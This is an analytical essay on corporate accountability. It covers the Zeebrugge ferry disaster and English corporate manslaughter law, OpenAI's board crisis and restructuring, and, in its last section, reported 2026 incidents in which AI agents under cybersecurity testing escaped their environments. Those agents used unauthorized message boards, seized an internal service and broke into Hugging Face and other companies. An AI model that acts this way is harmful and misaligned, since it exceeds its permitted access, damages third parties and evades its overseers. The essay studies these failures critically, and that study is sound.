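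Sheen traced much of the trouble to the company's offices on shore. In 1986 its operations manager at Zeebrugge had told staff to get full ships away fifteen minutes early and to put pressure on officers who were too slow. In 1985 one of the company's captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers passed the request around and mocked it, one asking whether captains needed an indicator to show that the man on the doors was "awake and sober". Other captains asked again in 1986, also without success. An assistant bosun on another of the company's ferries had already fallen asleep in 1983 and let it leave Dover with its doors open. The company fitted the lights within days of the disaster.

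Reason used the Herald in 1990 as an example of latent failures. The crew was overworked and short-handed, and managers were pressing it to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover. In Reason's view, the people on board had inherited defects that others created. He noted that Sheen's inquiry had reversed the usual practice of concentrating on those nearest the accident.

Sheen held everyone in management partly responsible and wrote that the company was infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness". "Sloppiness" seems the right word. Perrow's executive failure requires managers to recognize a danger and decide to accept it, and managers who joke about a sleeping seaman probably have not done that, although extreme carelessness can also be a crime.

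### Why the manslaughter case failed

Sheen suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer. An inquest jury later returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases. In June 1989 prosecutors charged seven individuals and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter. In October 1990 the judge, Mr Justice Turner, directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and the prosecution dropped its case against the other two.

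The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, explains the ruling in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996). Because manslaughter requires a guilty state of mind and a company has no mind, English courts had treated the thoughts and acts of the people who control a company as the company's own, a rule known as the identification doctrine. A company could therefore be guilty only if at least one of those people was personally guilty. Turner refused to let the jury combine the faults of several managers into one large fault by the company.

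The prosecution had to prove that each manager had been reckless, which meant showing that the risk of sailing with open doors was obvious and serious, and that the manager had either given it no thought or gone ahead regardless. The risk had to be obvious to a prudent person in the shipping business. The company's current and former captains testified that it had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described their own ships' precautions but did not call P&O's system obviously dangerous.

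This testimony is hard to reconcile with the repeated requests for warning lights, although a captain might want to know about a jammed door without imagining that the ship could put to sea with its doors wide open. The captains also had reason to testify carefully, because they had sailed under the same system and calling it obviously dangerous would have reflected badly on them. In either case, industry practice set the standard for what counted as obvious, so a company could defend itself by showing that its competitors had not seen the danger either.

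The identification doctrine also favored large companies. In a small firm, the person who runs the business usually runs the work, but in a large one several layers of managers share decisions, and perhaps none of them has done anything bad enough for a manslaughter conviction. The Law Commission noted that the Zeebrugge inquiry had found no individual in charge of safety, a fault that Sheen had criticized but that helped the company in court. The Commission also cited critics who warned that unscrupulous managers had an interest in handing safety to local branches or outside contractors. It knew of only four manslaughter prosecutions of companies in English history. The only conviction, in 1994, was of a company run by one man, whose guilt automatically made the company guilty.

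### Corporate manslaughter

The Commission proposed a new offense to avoid the problem. A company would be guilty if a failure in how it managed or organized its activities caused a death and its conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. The prosecution would not have to convict an individual or prove that the risk was obvious.

Parliament passed a version of the Commission's proposal eleven years later. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organization commits the offense if the way its activities are managed or organized causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. Unlike the proposal, the Act also requires senior management's part to be "a substantial element" in the breach. Senior management means the people with significant roles in deciding how to run the whole organization or a substantial part of it, or in actually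 running it.

A jury can now consider several senior managers' failings together, even if none of the managers is guilty alone. In a case like the Herald, it could weigh the confused orders, the pressure to sail early and the refusal to fit the lights. It would still have to decide how senior the people responsible were. The offense applies only to organizations, and the punishment is a fine. Holder, who campaigned for the law, had wanted it to send negligent bosses to prison.

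He writes that campaigners expected about 45 cases a year. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* counts 40 prosecutions in England and Wales between 2011 and 2023, with 29 convictions. By June 2024 the Service had told Holder of 32 convictions. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) describes three later guilty pleas, by UK Athletics (the sport's governing body), a children's nursery and a rainwater firm, bringing the total to at least 35 convictions by August 2026.

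Nearly all have been of small or medium-sized companies. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017), which also covers Northern Ireland, lists 25 convictions up to April 2017 and counts only one of the companies, CAV Aerospace, as large. These cases are more typical:

| Company and year of sentence | Size | Fine | People at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotswold Geotechnical, 2011 | 8 employees | £385,000 | Court halted the case against the sole director, who was terminally ill |
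| Lion Steel, 2012 | About 140 employees | £480,000 | Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges when the company pleaded guilty |
| J Murray & Son, 2013 | 16 employees | £100,000 | Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charge when the company pleaded guilty |
| Mobile Sweepers, 2014 | £12,000 in assets | £8,000 | Sole director fined £183,000 for a safety offense and disqualified for five years |
| Greenfeeds, 2022 | Run by a married couple | £2 million | Wife jailed for 13 years for manslaughter, husband for 20 months for safety offenses |

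At Lion Steel and J Murray, the cases against the directors ended when the company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors brought personal manslaughter charges in 13 of the 25 cases on Northumbria University's list, but obtained a conviction in only two. Directors usually have a say in how the company pleads, so a law aimed at companies has let them offer the company's guilty plea in exchange for an end to their own cases. The company then pays the fine, often in installments.

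### Is the senior management test to blame?

The law firm Bevan Brittan's *Fines and prison sentences for health and safety manslaughter offences* (2022) attributes the lack of large companies largely to the senior management test, because a death is much easier to link to the bosses of a small firm. If so, the Act retains much of the problem it was meant to solve.

Roper (2022) disagrees. She blames the low number of cases mainly on the complicated way the authorities investigate and prosecute deaths. She also thinks the gap between expected and actual cases is smaller than critics suppose, and that calling the Act a failure is unfair.

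A comparison within the United Kingdom gives her some support. The Act sets the same test throughout the country. Spencer reports in *The impact of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* that Scottish trade unions could find no recorded prosecution in Scotland since the Act took effect in 2008. Northern Ireland, with about a third of Scotland's population, had at least three convictions by the end of 2014. The numbers are tiny, but the wording of the Act cannot explain the difference. The wording may still explain why large companies are missing from the cases. To find out, we would need to know how many people die at companies of each size, since small firms may have more than their share of deaths.

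The 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, may provide a better test. Spencer writes that the police were investigating 19 organizations and 58 individuals, and that prosecutors did not expect to decide on charges before the end of 2026.

Prosecutors can now also use section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act. Since June 2026, it has made an organization guilty of any offense that a senior manager commits while acting within his or her authority. Hargreaves (2026) explains in *Section 250* that the test used to cover only economic crimes, and that good procedures are no defense. The section reaches further down the hierarchy than the old doctrine did, but the prosecution must still find one guilty person. It would probably not have changed the P&O verdict, because Turner found too little evidence against any of the senior defendants. The Law Commission thought he would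 have reached the same conclusion under the later test of gross negligence.

### Accident or crime?

Tombs and Whyte define safety crimes as violations of the law by employers that cause, or could cause, sudden death or injury through work. The definition requires neither a conviction nor intent to harm. It is therefore easier to apply than Perrow's idea of executive failure, which depends on what executives knew.

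They object to the word "accident" because it implies that a death has no offender. The aftermath of Zeebrugge shows that blaming a named person can also obscure the employer's responsibility. According to a March 1988 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Shipowners block safety plan*, British shipowners were resisting Sheen's recommendation to fit emergency escape doors. They argued that it was unfair to expect them to alter a whole fleet because one captain had sailed with his bow doors open. Stanley, who had admitted his mistake to the inquiry, suffered for it in his health, work and family life until he died at 58, according to KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster*.

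Tombs and Whyte also argue that official figures hide most of the harm. Britain's official count of deaths at work, recently about 140 a year, leaves out people killed on the roads while working. The Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety agency, has cited an estimate of more than twenty such deaths a week. Employers also report only around half of the lesser injuries that the law requires them to. But these figures count deaths and injuries, not offenses. Some of the road deaths will have been caused by another motorist's mistake, and an investigation would have to establish which employers broke the law. Most offenses injure nobody and are discovered only if an inspector visits.

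Finally, they argue that safety management itself takes a company's pursuit of profit for granted and treats lawbreaking as a kind of mistake. Reason's model partly supports this, since it includes violations by a ship's crew but classes a board's failings as "fallible decisions".

Their argument is limited because it depends on the law. A dangerous decision is not a safety crime if it is legal, and companies have some influence over what is legal. Until 1988, the year after the Herald sank, Parliament had not required the owners of certain ships to take all reasonable steps to ensure they were operated safely. Union Carbide's decision to store a poisonous chemical in large tanks at Bhopal may have killed more people than any breach of the rules there, but the concept of safety crime barely applies to it.

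### What enforcement achieves

Criminologists have long known that inspectors seldom prosecute. In a 1970 study, W. G. Carson examined the files of 200 firms in south-east England and found about 3,800 recorded breaches of factory law. Inspectors had prosecuted about 1.5 percent of them. Tombs and Whyte reported in *Regulatory Surrender* (2010) that the Health and Safety Executive's inspections had fallen by about two-thirds over roughly the previous decade, and its prosecutions by almost half. They interpret these declines as the result of a political decision to leave employers alone.

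It is harder to show that more enforcement would have saved lives. Holder credits the threat of prison with part of the fall in construction deaths, from 151 in 1990 to 51 in a recent year. But the Law Commission attributed a fall in deaths at work in the early 1990s, from 473 to 379 a year, largely to the decline of the construction industry. Inspectors also tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison can make inspections look harmful.

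David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

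The large fall in costs suggests that even serious injuries became rarer. An employer that fears inspectors might hide injuries instead of preventing them, but serious injuries are hard to conceal. If hiding explained the result, minor injuries should have disappeared from the records first.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied how publicity about safety penalties affects other workplaces nearby. In 2009 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. Johnson compared workplaces near employers penalized slightly above the threshold with workplaces near employers penalized slightly below it, because these employers were much alike except for the press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers,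 and injuries also fell. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

A press release could have worked by alerting other managers to a danger they had overlooked, which would support Reason's view. Johnson's evidence points more toward employers' fear of a costly reaction from their own workers. That fits Tombs and Whyte's view better, because it means employers could have complied earlier and did so when breaking the law became more expensive. Disasters are too rare for either study to show whether enforcement prevents them.

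### Who stops reporting?

Reason and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker worry, as Sagan did, that punishment teaches people to hide their mistakes and near misses.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Denmark, which in 2001 began protecting air traffic controllers and pilots who reported their own mistakes, except in cases such as sabotage. The air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Controllers had been hiding mistakes or not bothering to mention them, since they are very unlikely to have become so much more careless in a year.

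The argument for protecting people from punishment so that they report errors is much weaker for directors. A controller may be the only person who knows that two aircraft came too close, but a director's decisions are usually recorded in budgets, minutes and letters. A director also decides whether to pay for the repair. Stanley might have been more willing to admit to an earlier lapse if he had not feared punishment. The managers who refused the indicator lights had already received the warning, so the company would have learned nothing new if they had been promised immunity from prosecution.

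Fear of prison could still do harm at the top, because it gives directors a reason not to ask questions or keep written records. At Lion Steel, where a worker had fallen through a roof, the prosecution relied heavily on six years of letters about safety from the company's insurers, brokers and consultants. A director of the brokers admitted in court that such warnings were often "hyped up" to get clients' attention. After a case like that, a cautious company might ask its consultants to put less in writing.

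The law can reduce this temptation by making ignorance useless as a defense, and Britain's ordinary safety offenses already partly do this. The Law Commission explains that once the prosecution has shown that work in the employer's business exposed people to danger, the employer has to show that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent it. An employer that avoided finding out about the danger would struggle to show this. The argument from fear also explains little about how directors have behaved under the 2007 Act so far, since by 2017 only two of the first 25 convictions had come with a manslaughter conviction for a director or manager.

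## OpenAI's board, 2023–2026: who could overrule the chief executive

A board can dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, without the proof of guilt that a criminal court needs to punish a director. Perrow doubted that boards would often do this when executives fail, partly because workers get no vote. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did dismiss its chief executive, but the workers then got something close to a vote and used it to bring him back.

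### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. The founders soon quarreled about control. In its answer to a later lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said that the other founders had refused in 2017 and 2018 to give control to Elon Musk, who had pledged $1 billion, or to merge with his car company, Tesla. Sam Altman, who became chief executive in 2019, testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

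In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a share of future profits. Microsoft became the largest investor. The nonprofit's board governed the whole organization and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors. Most directors were independent and held no shares. Formally, the board could dismiss Altman without anyone else's permission.

In practice, the board depended on investors' money to pay for researchers and computers, and Altman controlled much of what the directors heard. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but worked only if the organization's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

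### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) lists the four remaining directors: McCauley, the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the policy researcher Helen Toner. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. They gave no example of what Altman had concealed, and did not accuse him of endangering anyone.

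Over the weekend Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and then any employee who wanted to join them. Staff wrote a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of their shares to outside investors that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

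The board appointed two interim chief executives, and neither would support it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, held the post for two days and spent them trying to get Altman reinstated. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

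### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the directors had legal authority, but the staff and Microsoft had more practical power. The staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. If they had gone, the board would have governed an organization with hardly any researchers. Sutskever testified that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right legally, since the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company. But the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose board had no such duty.

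These events fit well with Dekker and Nyce's view that power does not belong only to people at the top, although Dekker and Nyce were thinking of nurses and junior staff who want more safety. OpenAI's employees used their power against the only body whose duty was to put the mission before profit. It is hard to say how much the share sale influenced them. Nearly everyone who signed may have had a financial reason to want Altman back, but they also had jobs to protect, and many admired him. Sutskever, who also held shares, testified that he had not worried about losing them.

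The other explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and later said the episode had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

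Murati's position damaged the board most, because she agreed with much of its complaint. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her. Yet she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to stay, because she feared the company would collapse.

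The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions this conclusion in *As Anthropic Goes Public* but notes that people still dispute what happened. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted in good faith but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and his conduct did not require his removal. The summary also ruled out concerns about product safety as the reason for the dismissal.

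Perrow would have asked who commissioned the review. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a finding that let the company move on. Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to protect them, testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence. His own account of the process also matches the criticism in the summary.

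Both explanations are probably right, and the board's poor preparation was partly a result of Altman's power. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy made a quick vote possible but left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision. Still, because the directors expected so much resistance, they had more reason to prepare an explanation for the staff.

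### Safety staff leave

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team.

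Later that year OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. Under cross-examination she accepted that developing commercial products required enormous computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need that much.

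Sutskever resigned in the same month as Leike, but not in protest. He testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better.

People who left OpenAI had a financial reason to keep quiet about why. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. This does not prove that he knew, since he may have signed them without reading them closely. About a day later, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Whatever Altman knew, the agreements had discouraged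 the people best placed to warn outsiders. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's secrecy agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from going to the authorities.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days for safety checks that had once taken months. One tester had been given six months to examine the earlier GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made the tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That may be true, since a faster test can be just as good. Settling the question would require knowing how many dangerous abilities testers discovered only after a release, and whether that number rose as the tests became shorter.

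### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI wanted a structure that investors would find more normal. The attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object because they oversee the assets of charities. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, negotiated for a year and a half. In October 2025 he said he had won concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety and on keeping OpenAI in the state (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

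Under the new arrangement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and owns about 26 percent of it. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a "Class N" share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells that stake. The two states also required the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. A Foundation board committee can stop the release of a model.

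The last condition lets the directors halt a single model, whereas in 2023 their main power over Altman was to dismiss him. A halt would not threaten anyone's job, so the staff would have less reason to revolt. But it would still cost the company money, and the committee would still depend on employees to tell it what was wrong with the model.

Critics doubt that the directors would use these powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, where they must consider investors' interests. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add another director with no seat on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. He and Zico Kolter are now the only two such directors, and a majority requires six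 votes.

Separate boards would not necessarily solve the problem. In 2023 the independent directors held no shares and still lost their fight with the chief executive. But directors who also serve the company may be less likely to start such a fight. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined in July 2026, adding two more directors who know what investors expect. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects their appointments with a possible stock-market listing in 2027. In September, however, OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety as a reason, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

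A dispute that autumn raised the question of whether safety staff could bypass their managers without risking their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate break-ins by its AI agents, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but gave few details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

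The three addressed an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, including the one that can stop a release. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their warning that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Even a justified dismissal can discourage others from reporting problems, as Sagan warned.

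### What the witnesses said under oath

Musk, who by then owned a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. Besides damages, he wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A judge might therefore have removed Altman after the old board had failed to. Perrow had written that evidence of executive failure usually comes out only in court, and the trial in spring 2026 put people under oath who had previously said little.

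Murati gave the testimony most relevant to safety. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. The model may have been reviewed anyway. The AI news summary site tokenfeed reports that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer and then made sure that the safety board examined it.

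Musk's lawyers seem to have asked David Schizer about the same episode. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was their paid expert on nonprofits. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is persuasive about what directors should demand, but if Murati did send the model to the safety board, the first part of the assumption was wrong. Sutskever, who had described the episode in his memo, testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

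Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without informing it. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, they also worried that he had not disclosed possible conflicts of interest, and McCauley testified that he had misled another director about whether she wanted to remove Toner.

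Several of these witnesses had interests of their own. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, although Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Their accounts agree on the main complaint, that Altman was not always truthful with colleagues, but they are not fully independent, because Sutskever took much of his information from Murati.

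On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026), whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW). The trial produced the kind of testimony Perrow wanted, but the court never ruled on what that testimony proved.

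### Was it executive failure?

The five questions that helped to distinguish Millstone from Davis-Besse can be asked about the model that nearly skipped its review, and about the closing of the safety teams:

| | The safety review | The safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Altman, if Murati is right, told her that no review was necessary | The company's leaders; who made the decision is not established |
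| What warnings reached them? | Murati had doubts and checked with the lawyers; no warning that this model was dangerous has emerged | Leike said he had long disagreed with the leadership about its priorities |
| What did they know? | Whether Altman lied or misunderstood the lawyers is disputed | That Leike thought the work was short of resources; not that they agreed |
| Did anyone break the law? | Not established; the review was the company's own rule | Not established; the court dismissed Musk's claims as too late |
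| Who gained? | The company would have saved time | More computing power and staff for products, which investors and employees profit from |

Neither column amounts to executive failure, because nobody has shown that an executive recognized a danger and accepted it. The evidence about the review concerns Altman's honesty. Misleading a colleague about a safety check is serious, but a chief executive who does so may believe the check is unnecessary. Leike's complaint comes closer to what Perrow described at Millstone, where executives kept cutting after their own staff had warned them. But those warnings concerned reactors already breaking down, whereas Leike was mostly worried about AI systems that did not yet exist. An executive could honestly disagree with him about how soon the work would be needed.

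The answer to the last question also differs from Millstone, where the executives' pay rose as they cut maintenance. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. He may have had other financial interests, so the directors' worry about disclosure matters, but a simple profit motive fits him less well than the investors and the employees who signed the letter. He clearly gained one thing from the five days in November, a board without most of the people who had tried to remove him.

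## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

The dangers that worried Jan Leike in 2024 were easier to see by July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) could attack computer systems. Some of the agents left the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

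Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their own models had entered real organizations' systems during tests. Whether Perrow's argument applies depends on what the people in charge of the tests had been warned about, who approved the work, which precautions they left out, and whether they did so to save time or money.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

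The fullest account of the warnings comes from OpenAI itself. It published a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with a longer technical report on 26 August. They give this sequence:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- **27 June.** A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
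- **5 July.** Agents' activity had crashed an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and made repairs.
- **7 July.** The cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
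- **19 to 21 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st.

OpenAI writes in the technical report that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. A team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it. Vaughan described much the same problem at NASA, which she called "structural secrecy".

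The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI knew in late May. A team at OpenAI knew, which is not quite the same as the company knowing. The prosecution of P&O ran into a similar difficulty. As at Davis-Besse, the warnings reached the company, but it is unclear how far up they went.

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because the tests are supposed to measure the most a model can do. A model that refuses to hack anything will get a low score however dangerous it is.

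This reason does not explain everything OpenAI left out, because a monitor that only watches would not have lowered any scores. The company already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used the system on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate what the July version would have done, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

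It is harder to say who approved any of this. OpenAI attributes the 27 June advice to on-call staff but doesn't give the name or rank of whoever approved the 7 July restart. It has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, so the old rules were presumably unclear. In most companies, senior executives decide how much authority an on-call engineer has to stop expensive work, so what sounds like an ordinary organizational failure may also reflect their decisions.

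OpenAI does not give schedule or cost as a reason for the missing precautions. It comes closest when it says that its network controls "balanced security and utility" according to the threat as it then understood it. This is Reason's trade-off between protection and production, in almost the same words. OpenAI also says that it now uses significantly more computing power for monitoring. AI companies never have enough computing power, so cost may well have been a consideration earlier, but that is a guess, and there is no evidence here like the memos from Northeast Utilities.

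After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. These delays show that its executives were able to put safety ahead of the schedule. They also fit Reason's account of how managers react to a fright. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that a week after the disclosure Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. That shows commercial urgency about a release, but not about the tests.

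### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a government tester

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of OpenAI's main competitors. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to TechSpot, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. Apparently nobody at the company had noticed before the review. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

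The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment left them online. Anthropic called the error a "failure of operational security", and TechSpot traces it to a misunderstanding about the set-up. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests.

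Less has been confirmed about the other two companies. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | A team's sighting in May; alerts on 27 June and 5 July | None known before its own review | Not established |
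| Who approved the test | Not named; on-call staff let it continue on 27 June | Not named; a third party supplied the environment | Not established |
| Precautions missing | Usual safeguards, on purpose; monitoring | Usual safeguards, on purpose; isolation from the internet, by mistake | Not established |
| Schedule or cost given as a reason | No | No | Not established |

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute sells no products and has no competitors, so it is a useful comparison, like the missile officers at Malmstrom. Government testers can also be short of time, but competition for customers cannot be the whole explanation if a public body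 had a similar problem.

### Accident, sloppiness, pressure or choice

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists tasks that turned out to be impossible, models that kept trying anyway, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. In Perrow's terms, OpenAI is claiming that this was a system accident, and the interactions do seem to be the kind he meant. But a system accident also requires tight coupling, and OpenAI had plenty of slack. The trouble in July lasted eleven days and the earlier trouble lasted weeks. Staff could have stopped the tests at any point, and they considered doing so on 27 June. The incident even more clearly fails to meet Perrow's later definition, which requires everyone to be trying very hard to be safe.

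The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness", the word Mr Justice Sheen used of the ferry company in 1987. He points out that systems in this test are built to break into servers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also blames neglect of basic engineering practice. She adds that talk of "rogue" models is convenient for the company, because it makes the models sound powerful and takes attention off the people who ran them.

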